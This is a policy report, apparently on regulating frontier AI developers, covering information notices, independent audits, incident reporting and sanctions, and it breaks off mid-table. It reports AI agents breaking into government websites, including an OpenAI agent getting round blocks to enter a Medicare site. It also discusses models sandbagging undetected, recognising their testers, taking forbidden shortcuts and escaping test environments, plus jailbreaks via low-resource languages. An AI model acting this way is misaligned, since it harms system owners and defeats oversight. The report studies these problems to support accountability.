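A slow appeal could make the power useless. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, then by the end of a nine-month court case, new models would handle tasks about three and a half times as long as the model the regulator is studying can. The developer should therefore have to preserve its records and keep the model available while the tribunal decides.

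The law should also cover careless mistakes. Under older rules for video services, Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million in 2024 for inaccurate data about its parental controls. The next year it fined the owner of OnlyFans £1.05 million for wrong information about age checks. Ofcom did not have to prove intent to deceive in either case. Without similar civil fines, a developer could escape any penalty by showing that its mistake was careless rather than deliberate.

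### One notice from issue to answer

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed every attempt to take over a simulated water plant. AISI runs the same simulation and the model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts. On day 1 the regulator sends the developer a draft notice asking for:

1. The date of the company's test and the exact version of the model
2. The number of attempts, and how much text the model could generate in each
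3. A list of the safeguards that were on
4. The logs of every cyber test since January

On day 3, the developer objects that the last request would cover millions of files. The regulator narrows that request to the logs of the water-plant test and issues the final notice on day 5. The developer has ten working days to reply and must name a senior manager who will be responsible for the reply's accuracy.

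The answers arrive on day 19. The company made ten attempts and stopped each after two million tokens, while AISI had allowed 50 million. Both sides had reported honestly. AISI has found in other tests that raising the token limit changes how capable a model appears. Luck may also have played a part, because a model that succeeds 15% of the time will fail ten times in a row about one time in five.

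The regulator then orders the company to make 20 more attempts with the higher limit while officials watch remotely. The model succeeds four times, and the company corrects its report on day 40. If the logs had contained a success that the company had denied in its answers, the regulator would have had the main evidence for a prosecution. The model stays on sale throughout, because the regulator's power to get information does not allow it to stop a release.

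### How access fails

A company can comply with a notice by sending more documents than the regulator can read. If it sends 400,000 pages, an official who reads 500 a day will need 800 working days to read them. Officials could search the files with AI, but the model they use might come from the company under investigation. It is better to ask narrow questions and require a written answer to each, with references to the supporting documents. If the regulator often has to send a second notice to get an answer to the first, its questions are too broad or the company is stalling.

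Access can also come too late. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Each test report should therefore give the date access began, the release date and the version tested. If the usual time between access and release shrinks from six weeks to six days, the developer is still giving access, but the tests will miss much more. Even a long testing period is of little use if the developer keeps training the model after the testers have finished.

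The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently during a test. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A model that can work out who is testing it could also behave well only for the testers. Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Narayan told Parliament that some of the models in the summer's incidents had been told they were in a simulation, and kept acting as if this were true after they reached the real internet.

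Models might also hide what they can do. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team tried ten methods of detecting them. The second team could not reliably identify these models, even though it knew some of the models were underperforming.

Testers therefore need to compare their results with how a model behaves in ordinary use, but most records of that use are available only from the developer. A regulator could use a notice to request a random sample of agent logs from the three months after release, with customers' personal details removed. If agents took forbidden shortcuts in 1 in 1,000 tests but in 1 in 50 ordinary tasks of the same kind, the tests understated how often agents take such shortcuts in ordinary use.

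## Having independent auditors check developers' claims

A regulator that obtains a developer's logs still needs people who can judge them. AISI can test a model, but no British body has the job of checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework or whether its security works as described. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims as the third of ten gaps and wants the government to close it. Outside auditors could do much of this work by comparing a developer's claims or conduct with a stated standard.

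### Compliance, technical and organisational audits

| Audit | Question | Evidence the auditor needs | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Internal test reports, records of who approved a release and why, staff interviews | The company kept its promises, however weak they were |
| Technical | Is a claim about a model true? | Raw test records, the model with and without safeguards, freedom to run new tests | The claim held for one version under the conditions tested |
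| Organisational | Do security and governance work? | Access logs, attempted break-ins, budgets, board papers, staff interviews | The controls worked during the period examined |

A company can do well in a technical audit and badly in a compliance audit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Even though METR judged the risk to be low, a compliance auditor would still have to check what Anthropic's policy required once a model crossed the threshold.

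Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish between compliance, which is whether a company follows its safety framework, and adequacy, which is whether following it would keep risks low enough. Auditors can advise on adequacy, but the government should decide how much risk is acceptable.

Vague frameworks make compliance hard to judge. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating a framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. If an auditor had done this for OpenAI before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the two possible readings of its safeguards rule would have come up then instead of after the release.

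Audits also differ in how much they can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they get more confidential information and assess the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so developers could not comply with a law that required them. Until they are feasible, a country still needs penalties for lying to auditors, and every audit report should state its assurance level.

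### Auditing a claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and a regulator orders an audit.

The regulator must first define "meaningful". GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises a method by the researcher Luca Righetti for turning test results into estimates of risk. He estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That is equivalent to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. These figures are very uncertain, but if the harm rises in proportion, even an extra 2 in 100 would mean about 2,400 more expected deaths a year. The regulator might therefore set the limit at 2 in 100.

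The developer also has to say whether the model is unable to help or is able but refuses. The auditors check ability by testing a version of the model without safeguards, and check refusals by having experts try to get past the safeguards.

No single type of auditor is ideal for this audit. Homewood and colleagues rated the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance work and low on frontier AI expertise, and gave specialist evaluators such as METR the opposite ratings. They suggest combining the two kinds of auditor. The regulator could appoint an accounting firm to check the records and a biosecurity group to test the model, after both have declared any other business with the developer.

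The auditors then need the raw results of every biological test, including those the company left out of its published report. They also need to interview employees privately, without company lawyers in the room. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back if they fear retaliation or legal trouble.

In the fieldwork, the auditors repeat some of the company's tests and add their own. The most direct test is a trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks, with half the beginners using the model and half using only the internet. The research organisation Active Site ran such a trial in summer 2025 with 153 people. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet. With so few people, the result is also consistent with AI raising the success rate by about six percentage points, three times the limit in this example.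 To rule out a rise of two points, a trial would need roughly 2,000 people in each group.

Nobody will run a trial that large for each new model, so auditors will have to combine a smaller trial with evidence that is easier to gather, such as a test of whether the model can find the mistake in a failed experiment as well as a specialist can. They should also start out sceptical of developers' claims because, according to GovAI, language models have already passed capability levels that experts didn't expect until after 2030.

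The auditors send the developer a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and they keep a record of every change. They could find that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or can't settle it. After a trial like Active Site's, they would have to say that the evidence can't settle the claim. The developer could then stop claiming that the model lacks the ability and rely instead on its safeguards, which the auditors would test next.

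The regulator should get the full report, and the public should get a summary with the finding, the assurance level and the questions the auditors couldn't answer. Neither document needs to include the prompts that got past the safeguards, which should go only to the developer and a few vetted officials. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a flaw an attacker could use, as long as there is a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

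Finally, somebody has to check that the developer fixed the problems the auditors found. The auditors' conclusions should also lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. In this example, they would lapse if the developer retrained the model, loosened its safeguards or connected it to new laboratory software.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent promise to hire auditors is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord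 is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

On 3 December the White House announced that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their job is also unclear. Under the September text they assess whether the controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has them "monitor model safety", which could mean something quite different.

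Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited audits, so she would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that a developer could hire a firm to review controls it had helped design. The auditors also report to the company's board committee, so another government would see their findings only if the company chose to share them or a law required it.

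Some developers have already given outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. A regulator with the right to read the unredacted report could check that reasoning directly.

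In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
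- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

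Apollo's terms for publishing its findings on OpenAI are better than its access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of these terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A regulator could apply that last rule to every audit, so that readers can see where a company withheld its cooperation.

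These pilots are mostly technical audits. As described, none of OpenAI's four would check whether the company followed its safety framework, and none would test a claim about biological weapons.

### Reports by skilled persons

British law already lets some regulators order an audit. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, financial regulators can require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom a similar power over social media and search companies when it suspects a breach or wants to understand the risk of one.

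| | Financial regulators | Ofcom | Possible frontier AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | Ofcom, or the company with Ofcom's approval | The regulator |
| Who pays | The firm | The company | The developer, through a fee to the regulator |
| Who sees the report | The regulator and normally the firm; rarely the public | Ofcom; it has no general duty to publish | The regulator and the developer's board in full; the public in summary |
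| Who must help | The firm and its contractors | The company, its contractors, and current and former staff | The same as for Ofcom |

Using independent auditors suits a small regulator, because the regulator doesn't have to employ a biologist all year for one audit. The Financial Conduct Authority orders dozens of skilled-person reports, which are reviews by outside experts, each year.

The main weakness is delay. In January 2014 the authority commissioned a report on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers. It received the final version in September 2016 but published only a summary, in late 2017. A parliamentary committee released the full text in February 2018. An AI law would need a limit of perhaps 60 days, with an interim finding if the work takes longer.

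Existing powers don't cover companies simply because they develop frontier AI. A financial regulator could order a report on how a bank uses a model, but could order one on the model's developer only if the Treasury had designated the developer as critical to the financial system. A country without a skilled-person law can still get some audits through its own purchasing, for example by refusing to buy a model for hospitals until the developer provides a recent audit report.

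### Who pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues note that this pressure can be especially strong on small firms, for which one client may be a large share of revenue, and on firms that sell the same client other services. They also point out that a good reputation is valuable to an auditor, which gives it a reason to be strict.

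Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but since December 2025 the two have had a joint business group that helps companies adopt Claude, so Accenture earns more if customers trust the model. An auditor also has a conflict of interest if it might later sell itself to the company it audits, even if nobody has paid it. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

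The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

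The researchers changed several things at once, so the effect of the payment method alone is unknown. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's ability to help a terrorist. But a frontier AI regulator could copy all of these changes cheaply by charging developers a fee, choosing the auditors and asking AISI to repeat a few tests.

### Scarce auditors, unsettled standards and secrets

Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months to examine four claims about one developer's models. If ten developers each needed three audits of that size a year, the work would occupy 60 specialists full-time. If six countries each ordered their own set, it would take 360. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so even the current pilots draw on overlapping staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation scheme and a public "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation,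 modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. These measures would help maintain quality as the field grows, but they won't produce more experts quickly.

The small pool of auditors is also open to political attack. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement whose donors fund much AI safety research. A regulator can reduce this risk by publishing auditors' funding sources and using firms from different backgrounds.

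The lack of a settled standard is a good reason to limit what audits decide. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This matters most for technical audits, because compliance auditors can start with the company's own framework and security auditors with established standards such as ISO 27001. The regulator could require auditors of technical claims to explain their method and avoid a simple pass or fail. GovAI researchers have proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, which would at least let an auditor see exactly what a developer did.

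Developers also worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year across all those companies. But a single theft of a frontier model's weights would be irreversible. To reduce the risk, auditors can work on the developer's premises, as government testers can, with every file they open logged and no one person able to see everything. Some checks also require little access. For example, a compliance auditor could learn who approved a release from a few emails.

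### Ordering an audit or accepting a foreign one

A smaller country should normally accept a good foreign audit of what a model can do. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in Boston can also do so in Brisbane, and a second audit would take up the time of scarce experts. Before accepting a report, the regulator should confirm that it covers the version sold locally, find out who chose and paid the auditor, and read the full text. If the regulator can see only a redacted summary, it has to rely more on the auditor's reputation than on the evidence.

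Safeguards are better suited to a local audit because they can work differently from place to place. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of them, compared with under 1% in English. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but an American auditor may still test only in English. India could accept the American findings on the model's knowledge and order a much smaller audit of whether it refuses harmful requests in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali.

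A country should also order its own audit when an incident affects its citizens, when AISI or a similar body gets results that contradict the foreign report, or when no foreign auditor has looked at a model that local firms use. The last case will be common with Chinese open-weight models, since no Chinese developer signed the Accord. But without the developer's help, auditors could not check its training records or governance.

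Smaller countries have no right to see the reports that will be produced under the Accord. Asking for a confidential copy is a modest request, because the developer has already paid for the work. Britain could add this request to AISI's agreements, and Australia could add it to its planned standards. The US government might object, as it did in September when it asked developers to keep new models from AISI. A country that relies on foreign reports therefore still needs the legal power to order its own.

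Accepted reports need occasional checks as well. Each year the regulator could pick one or two at random and have AISI repeat part of the testing. If AISI keeps finding dangers that the same auditor missed, the regulator should stop accepting that auditor's work. It is also a bad sign if a developer changes auditors after an unfavourable report and the new auditor gives a favourable one even though the model hasn't changed.

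## Making developers report incidents

Audits happen months apart, so a regulator also needs to hear quickly when something goes wrong. Australia had no legal right to be told that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health website in June 2026. It found out 83 days later, from an email OpenAI chose to send.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. When websites refused its requests, the model found a way around the blocks, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency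 Services Australia.

There it retrieved public and non-public files, read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. The data were aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, who called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay in reporting it "utterly unacceptable".

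OpenAI's models also accessed sites other than Medicare's. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, covered the company's first list, and by early October OpenAI had confirmed access to data in at least five federal and state websites. OpenAI explained in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the access happened during internal training and evaluation. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so a reporting duty limited to released models would not have covered it.

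| Date in Canberra | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site (18 June in the US) | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber-security agency | 88 |
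| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

The breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Marles said Sam Altman hadn't mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

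Albanese told Altman that both the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to pass on partial information.

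The Australian government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so the email sat there for almost 36 hours, although Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, but the agency didn't contact the company for details until 22 September.

### Australian law and the government's response

Prosecutors would probably start with the Criminal Code. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about AI break-ins in general, lists unauthorised modification of data and unauthorised access to restricted data as offences that might apply. The agent seems to have done both. But the prosecution must prove that a person intended it, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have asked for a break-in. Australian law can attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, though most of the evidence of such a culture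 would be in San Francisco. The Privacy Act protects personal information, so it offers little help with aggregate statistics.

Neither law required OpenAI to tell anyone. Australia does require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, within 12 hours for the most serious and 72 hours for others. But an operator can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

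Albanese set up a taskforce led by his department, PM&C, and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious hacking but were not designed to identify novel incidents of this kind. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

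The review is surprisingly cautious about mandatory reporting. Its third recommendation is that the government "consider" time-bound reports on AI safety, including on misaligned behaviour (actions that an AI system's users did not intend). The government accepted this on 10 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government withheld the review's findings that day. The binding standards that Albanese announced at the same time go further, because they would require frontier companies to report incidents. How well that works will depend on how the standards define an incident and how soon companies must report one.

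A parliamentary committee had already gone further in October, asking for independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would help when a company delays reporting, but somebody would have to decide what the experts may read. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting.

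### Who told whom about the other incidents

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because of the Hugging Face break-in. After reporting that break-in on 21 July, it searched its older records, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its model had broken into three organisations' systems from a partner's test environment, after a misunderstanding about whether the environment had internet access. It had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Australia therefore learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, and the public learned of Anthropic's four cases from Anthropic. AISI, by contrast, recorded the unsanctioned actions in its July tests itself, because it ran the agents and had the logs.

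### The Medicare dates under three sets of rules

California, New York and the EU already have deadlines for reporting AI incidents, though New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. The dates below assume that each rule applied in 2026 and that the reporting period began on 12 August.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 5 days after learning of the model's role in a serious cyber-security breach |
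| Latest date for Medicare | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August |
| Does the breach count? | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable |
| Who gets the report? | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Must anyone tell Canberra? | No | No | No |

The deadlines are shorter for some emergencies. California gives a developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code, which developers sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

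All three deadlines would have expired at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. But a company can dispute when the clock started. If OpenAI had said that it "determined" the facts only when it finished investigating, an email on 10 September would have been on time even under New York's 72-hour rule. A better rule would start the clock when staff first have reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. The record of 12 August would meet that standard.

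The definitions are a bigger problem. California counts a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury, and by the time a theft does so, the thief may have had the model for a year. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's final text largely copies these definitions. The version its legislature first passed in June 2025 was wider, and covered a model acting without a user's request if this gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

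The EU code covers cyber attacks and the theft of model weights even when no one is injured, so it comes closest to covering the Medicare breach. OpenAI could still argue that a leak of health statistics isn't "serious", or that the rules don't cover an internal model that entered a computer in Australia. Lawyers already disagree about whether the Act covered the Hugging Face incident.

Even a report made on time to California or the EU would not have reached the Australian government automatically. California's emergency office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it has no duty to warn foreign governments, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to the reports. A smaller country therefore needs its own reporting duty, even if it copies the deadline from another jurisdiction.

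Britain has the same gap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as the sixth of ten gaps. The cyber bill requires notices within 24 and 72 hours, but they come from the operator of an essential service, who may know as little as Services Australia did.

### What should count as an incident

A harm test alone would have excluded the Medicare breach, which damaged almost nothing and yet gave the government its best evidence that agents could get into its systems. The duty should therefore also cover events that were dangerous without doing much damage. One possible set of triggers would be:

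| Event | When to report it | First notice |
|---|---|---|
| Death, serious injury or disruption of an essential service | The model may have contributed | 24 hours |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | The company reasonably suspects it, even if nobody has misused them | 24 hours |
| Entry into someone else's system without permission | Always, whatever the agent took | 72 hours |
| Loss of control inside the company | An agent disables monitoring, copies itself elsewhere or keeps going after a stop command | 72 hours |
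| Near miss | A safeguard stopped one of the events above | A quarterly summary, or 72 hours if others face the same danger |

Unauthorised entry is a good trigger for reporting because a developer can recognise it without deciding whether the agent was "misaligned" or how much harm it did. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government by 15 August, 26 days before it did.

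Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If an agent tries 40 times to escape its test environment and only the last barrier stops it each time, a regulator would want to know before that barrier fails. But a developer with good monitoring will record more near misses than a careless one, so a regulator that ranked companies by their totals would punish careful monitoring. It should instead examine how the attempts happened and whether the same safeguard keeps failing.

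### Who should report, and to whom

The developer should report any incident its own agents cause, including in training. When a deployer runs the agent, both companies should report what they know, because the deployer has the instructions and permissions, while the developer can see whether the model has done the same thing for other customers. The developer's report shouldn't excuse the deployer from reporting to its usual regulator, but one form could go to both authorities.

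Notices should go to a single national contact that somebody monitors day and night. That office could pass a report about a hospital to the hospital, the cyber-security agency and the AI testers at the same time. It also needs a deadline for passing reports on. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach Albanese's office, so even if OpenAI had sent it on 15 August, it would have arrived only on 24 August. Requiring officials to warn affected organisations within 24 hours would cost little and would put some of the burden on the government.

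The developer should also tell the affected organisation directly, since it may need to fix the vulnerability that day. A foreign developer could send the same notice to each country where it knows its agent entered a system. If it doesn't yet know which country a server is in, it should tell its home regulator and the site's owner first and correct the list of affected countries later. A company with no sales or staff in a country might ignore that country's rule, so the duty would work better against OpenAI than against an unknown developer of an open-weight model.

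Kwon's explanation for the delay is a good argument for reporting in stages. The first notice could be a page long and give the date, the system affected, what the developer knows and what it is still checking. The developer could add details within a week and send a full account of the causes within 60 days. The EU code has a similar sequence, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A regulator has to accept honest mistakes in early reports, or developers will go back to waiting until their lawyers are certain.

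### Keeping the evidence

California's form covers only the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description. That is enough for a first warning but not for an investigation. In the Medicare case, investigators would want the researchers' instructions to the agent, every action it took, the text it wrote while deciding what to do and the exact model version. They would also want to know who saw the first alert.

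The developer should preserve all of this as soon as it suspects an incident. The EU code requires companies to keep their incident records for at least five years, but that doesn't help if a company deletes its ordinary logs before it notices the incident. A law should therefore also make developers keep the logs of agents with internet access for at least a year.

The cost of storage isn't a convincing objection. OpenAI has been reviewing about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data, which would cost about $1 million a month to keep at a typical cloud price of around $20 per terabyte a month. In the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said the review itself was costing more than $500,000 a day.

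### Publishing reports and using them against the company

Publishing every notice immediately would tell attackers about weaknesses that nobody has fixed. The Australian documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The law could let the regulator delay publication while the affected organisation repairs its systems, perhaps for up to 30 days unless an independent official approves a longer delay. After that, the regulator should name the developer and the model and explain in general terms what happened.

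California will make less information public. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report of anonymised and combined information. The report may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but a hospital won't learn from it that the model behind its own agent has been breaking into other people's computers.

A harder question is whether the regulator may use a report to punish the company that sent it. Engineers will write less if they think their reports will be used against their employer. American aviation has a long-standing compromise. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA within ten days and usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

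Full immunity for developers would be too generous, because pilots risk their own lives when they make mistakes, whereas a developer's agent mostly endangers other people. A frontier law could bar the regulator from using a prompt and honest report as evidence for a fine, while letting it demand the underlying logs and act on those. The protection shouldn't cover late or false reports, or stop victims from suing. If admitting to a break-in can cost $50 million and failing to report it only $1 million, some companies will risk not reporting it.

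Australia needs to decide how reporting an incident affects a developer's liability before it creates the "failure to prevent" offence it is considering. Otherwise, OpenAI might have criminal lawyers write its next email about an incident and disclose as little as possible. The offence could treat a prompt report as evidence in the company's favour, without making it a complete defence.

### Too few reports, too many, and the incidents nobody sees

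California's definition of a reportable incident is clearly too narrow, since officials there said the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify. A regulator can check for this problem each year by listing the incidents it learned about from the press, victims and testers, and counting how many the law required somebody to report. If only two out of fifteen had to be reported, the definition needs changing even if every company has complied.

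A duty to report all "misaligned behaviour" would instead produce too many reports. OpenAI's search covered billions of training and test runs. If one run in a million included behaviour its users hadn't intended, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them about minor errors such as an agent renaming the wrong file.

After new data protection rules took effect in Britain in May 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office received about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third concerned breaches that nobody needed to report. A duty based on unauthorised entry would probably be much more manageable, judging by OpenAI's warnings to more than 100 organisations. Those warnings covered the whole world and followed a search of old records, so a single country might get a handful from one developer. If a regulator can't read each first notice within a day, it should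 move the less serious categories into the quarterly summary.

Neither change helps with incidents that the developer never detects. In the Medicare case, at least 29 of the 83 days passed after OpenAI had recorded the breach. A strict deadline could have removed most of those days, but it couldn't have shortened the time before them. The law therefore also needs to require developers to look for incidents. If developers had been required to check their agents' internet activity within 14 days and report break-ins within 72 hours of finding them, the Australian government would have heard by 6 July.

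OpenAI now has extra monitoring that lets staff stop a training run when a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Smaller developers couldn't afford a search like OpenAI's, which at its present rate would cost over $180 million a year, but they have fewer logs to search. They could reduce the work by giving agents access only to the sites a task requires.

When a developer reports no incidents, outsiders also can't easily tell whether there were none. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company hadn't found any unauthorised access to the country's government systems, "and we have looked". That may well be right, but the Australian government couldn't check it. Developers could make checking easier by publishing the network addresses that their agents use, so that site owners could search their own records for them. Several developers already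 do this for the programs that collect web pages.

A regulator could also measure how many incidents go unreported. Security teams often set up decoy computers that have no real users, so anyone who uses one is an intruder. The Australian Signals Directorate could run a few that look like government statistics sites and record when an AI agent gets past the public pages. If it traced ten break-ins to one developer, and the developer reported only four, the regulator would know that the company's monitoring was missing break-ins or that its staff were not reporting all the ones they found.

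## Stopping a model, fining a company and reaching it abroad

Suppose a regulator learns from the decoy computers that a developer reported only four of ten break-ins, and from the developer's internal messages that staff knew about the other six. The regulator could publish its findings, order the company to change its tests, fine it, prosecute a manager or take the model off the market. A rich company can easily ignore the milder measures, while a withdrawal might do more harm to the hospitals that use the model than to the developer.

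### From a warning to a withdrawal

Britain has no set of sanctions for frontier developers. The table shows a set that a British law could include, adapted mostly from online safety and workplace safety law.

| Sanction | What the regulator must show | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
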